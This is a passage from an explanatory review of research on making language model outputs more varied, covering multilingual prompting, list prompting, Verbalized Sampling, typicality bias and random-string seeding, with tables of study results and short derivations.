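On grade-school maths problems, multilingual prompting made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and lowered that of GPT-4o and Llama 70B by around 5%. Llama's loss came mainly from Japanese, where it solved 12.8% of the problems, compared with 24.4% in English and 23.2% in Chinese. It often did not follow the instruction to reply in Japanese with only a number, so formatting explains part of the drop.

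### Does the language make a simulation more accurate?

Answers can be more varied without resembling those of people who speak the languages. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) tested for this resemblance in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* by simulating an experiment that had 7,286 participants from 14 European countries and Israel. The participants had read a news article predicting economic decline, some versions of which blamed politicians, immigrants or both. They then rated how much they agreed with its message and how willing they were to act on it.

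The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each participant's profile and fitted the same regression to the real and simulated ratings. They checked whether each effect had the same sign in both regressions. For example, if Greeks were more persuaded than the average participant, the simulated Greeks should be too. The signs of the country effects matched 51% of the time when the English prompt omitted the participant's country and 70% when it stated the country. When the researchers also translated the prompts into each participant's native language, the signs no longer matched significantly more often than chance.

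Assigning languages to participants at random worked about as well as using English throughout, so foreign-language text was not harmful in itself. But when everyone from a country received the same language, it shifted the whole country's average, often in the wrong direction. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a shift in the wrong direction can still make the pooled answers more varied. For imitating the people of a particular country, the evidence from GPT-3.5 favours an English prompt that names the country.

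Newer models also answer differently when prompted in a language than when told in English to answer as a native speaker of it. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave 600 requests for personal advice to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages, they compared answers the model gave in English as a "native speaker" with answers it gave when asked in the language itself, which they then translated into English.

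The models also chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time with plain English prompts, 32.3% with the English personas and 28.8% in the other languages. Across all three options, the total variation distance from the plain English answers was 0.06 for the other languages and 0.02 for the personas. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the direction stayed the same in all 12 languages when the researchers kept only the best-translated questions. The researchers did not compare the advice with that of real speakers, so the results don't show that either method is more authentic.

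Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared models with people. They asked 644 native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, some alone and others with help from AI. They then had three models write metaphors as personas based on the same people. In the first version, all the personas wrote in English. In the second, personas of people who had worked in their native language wrote in that language and translated the result.

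Writing in native languages made the simulated metaphors more varied in all three models. In GPT-4o mini, the average similarity between each metaphor and the centre of the rest fell from 0.70 to 0.61. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.53, but even the least varied human group, people who had received ideas from AI, scored 0.46. Raising the temperature did not close the gap either. Similarity levelled off at around 0.50, except in GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2, where 14% of the words were gibberish. The task was short and narrow, but the results show that adding languages does not always bring a model up to the human level of variety.

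### Thinking in other languages

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so the thoughts can be in another language while the question and answer stay in English. Xu and Zhang tested this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into another language, and the model usually continued in that language. When the reasoning ended, they inserted an English sentence telling the model to answer in English. This method requires the user to write the start of the model's reasoning, which ordinary chat windows do not allow.

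The study compared two ways of drawing 15 answers. Single-language sampling uses the same thinking language every time, while mixed-language sampling uses each of 15 languages once. The table shows the Distinct Score (different answers per sample) on 100 open-ended questions from the NoveltyBench benchmark, at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Best single language | Mixed languages |
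|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 52.1% |

Fifteen samples from Qwen3-8B contained about 4.3 different answers with English thinking and 6.6 with mixed languages. Roughly half of the increase came from thinking in a language other than English, and half from mixing languages. On a second set of 100 questions, the scores were lower, and mixing accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen models. Mixing also means the user does not have to find the best language, which varied between models.

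The advantage grew with more samples. Xu and Zhang drew up to 200 answers from Qwen3-8B, picking thinking languages at random from about 100. New answers became rarer as the sample grew, but more slowly than with any of the four single languages tested.

Using several languages may also vary the reasoning itself. *ExpLang* (2026) compares 12 attempts at each competition maths problem, using English summaries so that language would not count as a difference. Thinking in several languages produced 1.9 more groups of similar reasoning per problem than thinking in English on one benchmark, and 2.6 more on another.

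### Why do some languages produce more variety?

Xu and Zhang averaged the model's internal activations while it thought in each language, then measured how far each average was from the average for English. Languages further from English tended to produce more varied answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 on NoveltyBench. Hebrew, for example, was far from English and did well in every model, while Chinese was closer and did poorly. They suggest that distant languages take the model into regions of its "thinking space" where English habits have less influence.

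A simpler explanation is that models are worse at those languages. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 23 open models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. In every language, a model's answers to the same prompt were more alike than different people's answers (average similarity 0.86 versus 0.66). The gap was larger in languages the model translated into well, and smallest in Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst.

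Some of the apparent variety in the smallest models came from failed output, such as the incoherent strings Gemma 3 270M wrote in Japanese and Basque. But the link between weaker translation skill and greater variety remained after Davey and colleagues excluded cases where a model often failed to write in the right language, so such failures don't fully explain it. The study is observational and cannot show that weaker skill causes the variety, but it suggests that gains from distant languages could shrink as models improve.

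The quality scores in Xu and Zhang's study are only partial evidence of how thinking in other languages affects quality. GPT-4o-mini rated the English answers for relevance and clarity, and thinking in other languages lowered the average by 1 to 2 points out of 100. Quality fell further for some of the languages that increased diversity most. In DeepSeek-14B, thinking in Hebrew raised the Distinct Score from 38% to 50% but lowered quality from 96 to 89. The paper also prints identical quality scores for the Qwen models on both sets of questions, probably because of a copying error, so their quality on at least one set is uncertain.

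### A test of cultural variety

Xu and Zhang also compared their method with others on multiple-choice questions about culture. They drew 15 answers to each of 282 questions from the World Values Survey and calculated the normalised entropy on a scale from 0 to 100. Their version of multilingual prompting translated the questions into the other 14 languages but added no cultural cues, so it was weaker than the method Wang and colleagues proposed.

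| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English thinking, T = 0.6 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| English thinking, T = 1 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Request for a novel answer | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Translated questions | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Mixed thinking languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixing thinking languages did best in three of the four models. In Qwen3-32B, adding one English sentence, "Please try to provide a novel answer", did better. On 402 questions about everyday life in different countries, mixing thinking languages did best in every model, but it beat translating the questions by only 0.6 to 2.4 points.

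Translation alone increased entropy in all four models, unlike in the pilot tests by Wang and colleagues. The larger number of languages, the newer models or the different questions could explain the difference. But Xu and Zhang did not compare the models' answers with each country's answers in the World Values Survey, so the test does not show that any of these methods represents cultures more faithfully.

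## Does asking for several answers at once give more variety?

A user who translates a question or adds a persona has to decide in advance what will vary. List prompting, which means asking for several answers in one reply, leaves that decision to the model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a joke about cars five times, and it replied every time that a car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. When they asked for several jokes with a probability for each, they got five different ones. Later studies disagree about whether the probabilities matter or a plain list works just as well.

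### Why a list differs from repeated calls

Repeated calls all start from the same prompt, so nothing stops the model from giving its favourite answer every time. In a list, the earlier answers are part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. If y₁ to yₖ are whole answers, the probability of the list is

p(y₁, …, yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

With separate calls, every factor would simply be p(yᵢ | x).

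Suppose a model tells one joke 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. Five separate calls produce 1.9 different jokes on average, while a single call that lists five jokes without repeats produces five. Geng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) that a capable model can write such a list even if it always picks the most likely token, because it can see what it has already written. The variety in a list therefore depends less on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities and more on how well it follows instructions.

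Asking for several answers at once adds variety only within that list. If the user requests a second list in a new conversation, the first is not in the model's context, so any difference between the two again depends on random sampling. Ten lists from a model that always gives the same five jokes will contain only five different jokes. One very long list would avoid this problem, but the later items tend to be repetitive or poor.

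Liu and colleagues measured both the gain in variety and the loss of quality. They collected 50 answers to each request in a set from real users, asking for one answer per call, two per call, or as many as the model could think of. The table shows the results when they picked one of 18 open models at random for each request.

| Answers requested per call | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Diversity coverage |
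|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers at once doubled the number of different ones but lowered their quality, which fell further towards the end of each list. The answers also became shorter. On a second set of questions, their average length fell by about two-thirds.

The user can also ask for answers one at a time in the same conversation, which is called multi-turn prompting. Hayati and colleagues used one form of it, step-by-step recall, to collect opinions. The model has all its earlier answers in context, but each new answer takes another call, and the model has to process a longer conversation each time.

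### What Verbalized Sampling adds

Verbalized Sampling is list prompting in which the model also states a probability for each answer. The short prompt is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A longer version includes an instruction to "sample at random from the full distribution", or only from answers with a probability below 0.10. The table compares the methods for a user who wants 30 jokes and asks for five per list.

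| Method | Request | Calls | Earlier jokes the model can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | A joke about coffee | 30 | None |
| Multi-turn prompting | Another joke about coffee | 30 | All |
| List prompting | Five jokes about coffee | 6 | Those in the same list |
| Verbalized Sampling | Five jokes with their probabilities | 6 | Those in the same list |

Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants. One asks the model to reason before it writes the list, and the other asks for further lists in the same conversation.

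In its ICML 2026 abstract, *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the increase in variety to relieving the pressure to give a single "typical" answer. But asking for a plain list relieves that pressure too, so this explanation doesn't show why the prompt should also ask for probabilities.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues begin by explaining why models repeat themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate answers for post-training share this preference, the reward that the training maximises will include a bonus for typical text:

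r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well answer y does the task, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives that answer, which is used to measure how typical it is. The strength of the bias is α, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Training on human preferences usually maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, where β sets the size of the penalty. The solution to that problem is

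π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. This leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

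If two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so their relative probability depends only on typicality. With an α of 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. An answer that was twice as likely as another in the base model then becomes about 100 times as likely (2^6.7) after training. Training therefore has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of about 0.15 (1/6.7).

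The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

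They also examined four preference datasets with five other base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these datasets, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.

The evidence that ratings favour typical text is fairly strong, although typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, and matching answers on correctness would not rule that out. The evidence that the bias is large enough to cause mode collapse is weaker, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two 100-token answers, the equivalent α is therefore 0.0057 instead of 0.57. With the same β, γ is then 1.057, and a 2:1 preference becomes only 2.08:1. The increase to 100:1 applies to single-token answers.

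### Can a model collapse to a varied answer?

Typicality bias might explain why a model repeats itself, but not why asking for probabilities would help. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. Asked for a joke, it gives the most typical joke. Asked for a list of jokes, it gives the most typical list, and picking from that list at random gives each joke an equal chance. Asked for jokes with probabilities, it describes a distribution, which could be as varied as the base model's own.

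The proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely, so it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. It also assumes that the user picks from a list at random, using the stated probabilities if there are any and equal ones otherwise. If the reply lists every possible answer with the probability the base model gives it, the user's picks follow the base model's distribution exactly. If each stated probability is off by at most some small amount, the user's chance of picking each answer is off by no more than that amount.

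The proof shows that a reply could describe the base model's distribution, but not that a real model would write such a reply. Its conditions are plausible for a question with 50 possible answers, but no reply can list every possible story. A completely collapsed model that writes five stories per reply would write the same five every time. The proof also assumes that the items in a plain list are all different. But a list can repeat items to represent an uneven distribution, as GPT-4o's lists of 20 did in Jang and colleagues' study.

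Zhang and colleagues tested the claim by asking models to name US states. They counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents, to estimate what models learn in pretraining. They compared the resulting distribution with the model's stated probabilities for Verbalized Sampling, and with the frequencies of the answers for the other methods. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 for a perfect match.

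| Model and target | Direct | List | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, web frequencies | 14.89 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1, equal frequencies | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, web frequencies | 16.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, equal frequencies | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The probabilities matched the web frequencies much better than the lists did, so they were informative. But the lists gave every state an equal chance, which is better for someone who just wants a random state. The test was also easy, since the model could name every possible answer in one reply.

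### Results on poems, stories and jokes

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt and five answers per list. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
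|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| Multi-turn prompting | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List prompting | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling, reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

In the paper's main result, standard Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on diversity as direct sampling. Most of that increase came from asking for a list. Plain lists produced 59% of the increase for stories, 66% for poems and 85% for jokes, and Verbalized Sampling scored only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high as plain lists. For poems, plain lists were slightly more varied than Verbalized Sampling in two of the nine models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

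The variant with reasoning did best, but there was no plain list with reasoning for comparison, so its advantage could come from the reasoning alone.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality of the writing. For stories, the average score fell from 59.7 out of 100 with direct sampling to 56.9 with lists and 56.5 with Verbalized Sampling. For poems, both methods lowered the average score by about one point. The drop was larger for Llama 3.1 70B, whose poem score fell from 48.7 to 41.5 with either method.

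People also rated the similarity of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list again produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, but almost none for stories. The story result is therefore the best evidence that asking for probabilities adds something, though each figure comes from one model and 30 pairs of answers.

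### How much of the lost diversity returns?

Zhang and colleagues generated poems with successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints, to see how post-training affects each method. The base model's diversity was 45.4. With direct sampling, diversity fell to 20.8 after fine-tuning and to 10.8 after preference optimisation. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout post-training. After preference optimisation, Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct sampling.

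Typicality bias in the preference ratings can explain only the later part of the drop in diversity with direct sampling. More than two-thirds of the drop occurred during fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any ratings.

Verbalized Sampling also does not elicit everything a base model learned. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with the corresponding layers of their base models. This made answers to open-ended questions more diverse in three model families, even when all versions received the same Verbalized Sampling prompt.

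### Open questions and simulated dialogue

Zhang and colleagues also tested 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a chemical element. They collected 100 answers per question, in lists of 20, and measured the share of correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Method | Correct answers covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 10% | 100% |
| Multi-turn prompting | 51% | 96% |
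| List prompting | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 67% | 96% |
| Verbalized Sampling, several turns | 71% | 96% |

A plain list and standard Verbalized Sampling differ little here. Multi-turn prompting was unreliable. It covered as much as a list in DeepSeek-R1, but only 20% in Claude 4 Sonnet, where a list covered 60%. This may be because the follow-up prompt asked for "another response" without asking for a different one.

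In another test, a model played someone deciding how much of a $2 payment to give to charity, while GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them to donate. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and software chose one. The researchers compared the donations with those of real people, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The gap averaged 0.39 with direct sampling, 0.29 with plain lists and 0.20 to 0.25 with two versions of Verbalized Sampling. The error for individual donations fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, so the method made the simulated group more realistic but barely improved predictions of what each person would give.

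### The probability threshold as a control

A user can adjust Verbalized Sampling by asking only for answers with a probability below a chosen threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 down to 0.001 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the diversity of poems, stories and jokes generally increased as the threshold fell. For open questions, GPT-4.1 had its best coverage at a threshold of about 0.1. Its coverage dropped slightly at 0.01, and lower thresholds often led to empty replies. Accuracy also declined as the threshold fell.

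For a story, the threshold cannot be a literal probability. If a model gave each token a probability of 50%, a particular 200-token story would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, far below any threshold in the experiment. The threshold probably works as a request for something unusual. Zhang and colleagues say that plain lists cannot be adjusted in this way, but they did not test a list prompt that asked for unusual answers. When Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit", the word "unusual" tripled the number of different answers.

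### Do stronger models benefit more?

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones. They compared GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows each model's gain from standard Verbalized Sampling over direct sampling.

| Model | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
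| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

With the standard prompt, the larger model gained more only on Gemini's poems and slightly less in every other comparison. The variant with reasoning better supports the claim that larger models gain more when the task is writing poems, where it added 15.0 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.6 in GPT-4.1 mini.

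The larger models did lose less quality, which may be the more useful result. For stories, standard Verbalized Sampling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's quality score by 6.7 points and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### A comparison that found no advantage

Liu and colleagues left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments because asking for a probability with each answer worked about as well as asking for a plain list, or worse. They tested both prompts with the instruction in the user's message and again with it in the system message, which sets general rules for the conversation. For Verbalized Sampling, the system message was the original prompt, changed to ask for all possible answers instead of five.

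The first table shows the percentage of correct answers covered on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week.

| Model and prompt | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user message | 48.0 | 88.6 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| – with probabilities | 48.0 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama 8B, system message | 43.4 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
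| – with probabilities | 44.1 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o, user message | 48.2 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| – with probabilities | 46.6 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o, system message | 43.8 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| – with probabilities | 44.5 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 92.0 |

The second table shows diversity coverage on open-ended requests. A score of 100 would require 200 different answers of the highest quality, so 50 answers can score at most 25.

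| Model and prompt | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user message | 3.0 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| – with probabilities | 3.0 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 8B, system message | 2.4 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 24.6 |
| – with probabilities | 2.8 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, user message | 3.5 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| – with probabilities | 3.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
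| GPT-4o, system message | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| – with probabilities | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

Adding probabilities to the system message usually helped a little. Adding them to the user's message made GPT-4o's coverage worse on both sets of questions. For Llama, it helped slightly on the simple questions but not on the open-ended ones. The wording and position of the instruction mattered more. For GPT-4o, the plain list in the user's message scored 24.8 on 200 open-ended answers, compared with 17.5 for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

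### What explains the disagreement?

One likely reason is that the studies measured variety differently. Zhang and colleagues used average embedding distance for creative writing, which hardly reflects repetition between lists, while Liu and colleagues used a coverage measure, which reflects it fully. For example, if a model writes the same list of five jokes six times, only 75 of the 435 pairs among the 30 jokes are identical. If all the different jokes are equally far apart, the average distance is still 83% of what it would be with 30 different jokes. Verbalized Sampling may therefore make answers less alike without producing many more different ones. The results on open questions fit this explanation, since Zhang and colleagues measured coverage there and found a difference of only three percentage points.

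The plain list prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues asked for a number of "responses" without asking for variety, while Liu and colleagues asked for every answer the model could think of. *Gacha Decoding* asked for distinct and varied responses, and its plain lists often did better than Verbalized Sampling. Mentioning a "full distribution" may tell the model to cover a range of answers, which a better list prompt can do directly.

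Geng and colleagues suggest that their result may also come from tuning the number of answers per list and collecting up to 512 answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues used lists of five for creative writing. When they varied list length from 1 to 20 for poems, longer lists increased diversity and lowered quality, but Verbalized Sampling balanced the two better than plain lists did. List length alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, at least for 30 or so poems.

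Differences between models don't fully explain it either. Llama 8B and GPT-4o are weaker than most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, which could explain the small effect Liu and colleagues found. But Geng and colleagues used much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The output format could also affect the comparison. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) varied the format of replies to requests such as "Name a color" and reported that structured formats reduce diversity. Zhang and colleagues used a different format for each method: plain text for direct sampling, a Python list for list prompting, and JSON (a structured data format) for Verbalized Sampling. None of these comparisons separates the effect of asking for probabilities from the effect of the format.

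### Do the stated probabilities do any work?

In the tests on creative writing and open questions, Zhang and colleagues kept every answer, whatever probability the model gave it. Asking for probabilities could therefore increase diversity only by changing what the model wrote.

How the number is defined seems to matter little. The researchers tried seven definitions for poems and open questions, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. All seven increased the diversity of poems, and none was consistently better than the others. In the donation test, software came closer to the real distribution when it picked evenly from the candidates than when it followed the stated probabilities (0.20 versus 0.25). However, the number of candidates also differed, since the model chose it in the first case and the researchers fixed it at five in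 the second.

Asking for probabilities is useful when the frequencies of the answers matter, as they did for the US states and for the survey questions where GPT-4o was more accurate describing the distribution of answers than answering as personas. For a brainstorm, asking for a plain list of distinct answers is simpler and probably about as good.

### Varied candidates for human raters

List prompting can also improve the data that developers use for post-training. In a preference dataset, human raters choose the best of several candidate answers, usually written by language models. Some people struggling with a loss would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, developers cannot learn about this difference from the raters' choices.

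In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers to everyday requests, and compared their preferences with the output of 21 models. The answers differed along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly always favoured secular and self-expression values.

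The researchers then compared two ways of producing four candidates. In the first, they sampled four separate answers at a temperature of 1. In the second, they used a single prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", which didn't name any of the values. The table shows how often at least one of the four candidates expressed each neglected value, averaged over the models.

| Value | Separate answers | One list of four |
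|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Raising the temperature did not have the same effect, since coverage did not rise steadily from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The listed candidates also made the preferences easier to learn. In training experiments, lists from one model worked much better than separate answers from 21 models.

The prompt asks for several answers and for diverse values at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The combined effect matters for collecting preferences, and the researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Varied candidates give raters a real choice, but they don't remove typicality bias, because raters can still favour the most familiar of the four.

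## Can the randomness be put into the prompt instead?

Separate lists from the same prompt tend to repeat one another, because only token sampling makes them differ. A user can avoid this by adding different, randomly chosen text to each prompt. The earlier decomposition of entropy implies that this text adds variety only as far as the answers depend on it. A random string contains no information about the answer, an unrelated word contains hardly any, a short plan contains some, and an outline contains a good deal. The methods below are in that order, and those that add more informative text generally work better.

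### Random strings

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had the model make up the random text itself. Their prompt sets out three steps:

1. The model writes a random string with no obvious pattern.
2. It uses the whole string to calculate a choice, and writes out its working.
3. It gives the answer.

The prompt is the same for every call, so the randomness still comes from token sampling. But a model that is strongly biased toward "heads" over "tails" may be less biased when it generates the characters of a meaningless string, and the calculation combines the randomness of all of them.

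The models often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after division. For example, the codes in "k7Qz" are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. To choose between rock, paper and scissors, the model divides by 3 and gets a remainder of 2, which selects scissors if rock is 0 and paper is 1. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, it can divide by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 5, so the answer is tails.

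Misaki and Akiba prove that longer strings make the sum more even. If the characters are independent and the number of options M is prime, the total variation distance (TV) from an even spread is at most

½ × √(M − 1) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × … × 2dₙ

plus an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Here dᵢ is the TV between the remainders of character i and an even spread. With three options and a d of 0.25 for every character, a ten-character string brings the limit down to 0.0007. A second theorem covers characters that depend on earlier ones, but it requires a more elaborate calculation.

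The table shows the average total variation distance (TV) from the requested distribution over ten runs of 100 answers each. In the nine-way choice, one option should appear 36% of the time and the others 8% each.

| Model | 30/70, plain | 30/70, string | Nine-way, plain | Nine-way, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
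| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

An ordinary software random number generator scored 0.04 and 0.13. By that standard, the two models with the longest written reasoning, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to ideal sampling. GPT-4o also improved, although it had failed when Jang and colleagues told it to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose.

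The method fails when the model takes a shortcut, such as deciding from the first character of the string alone. In 1,000 fair coin flips, QwQ-32B began 947 of its strings with "7". It used only the first character in 50 of the flips, and 45 of those strings began with "7", of which 43 led to tails. The length of the string also affects the result. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1 had a TV of 0.45 with strings of 8 characters, 0.14 with about 24 and 0.26 with about 140. The TV probably rose for the longest strings because the model made more arithmetic mistakes on them.

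For open-ended questions, the prompt tells the model to use the string to produce one diverse response. Misaki and Akiba tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 NoveltyBench questions, with eight answers per question. The baseline prompt also asked for a different answer each time.

| Method | Different answers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, T = 0.6 | 4.70 |
| Baseline, T = 1 | 5.57 |
| Paraphrased questions | 5.63 |
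| Random string from software | 6.00 |
| Random string from the model | 6.19 |

The model usually wrote a list of possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template and used the string several times to fill in the details. The string therefore helped the model choose among ideas it could already list.

### Unrelated words

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word or sentence before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". One prompt began "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain" and then asked for fruits high in vitamin C. The prompts did not tell the model to use the added text.

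Each of 100 requests was sent 100 times at a temperature of 0.9. Each reply listed 10 names, which made 1,000 names per request. The table shows the median number of different names among those 1,000, where 10 would mean that every list was the same.

| Model | Plain request | Random word | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |
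| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |

Only the smallest model, Gemma, changed much, and most of its new names were rare. Its average entropy rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to about 18. Agrawal and Goyal describe the gains as relatively small. They noticed no irrelevant answers but did not measure accuracy, so some of the new names could be wrong.

Adding two, five or ten words instead of one made no significant difference. In Gemma, meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" produced the same scores as real words, to the last printed digit. Unless the table repeats a result by mistake, the words acted only as noise.

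### A short plan first

*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) splits the writing of each answer into two stages. The model first writes an "intent", a few keywords or a short summary of the answer to come, and then writes the answer with the intent in context. The method samples the intent at a higher temperature than the answer, because changing one keyword can change the whole answer, while a random slip in the answer itself may only spoil a sentence.

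If Z is the intent and Y the answer to a given request, then

H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(Z|Y)

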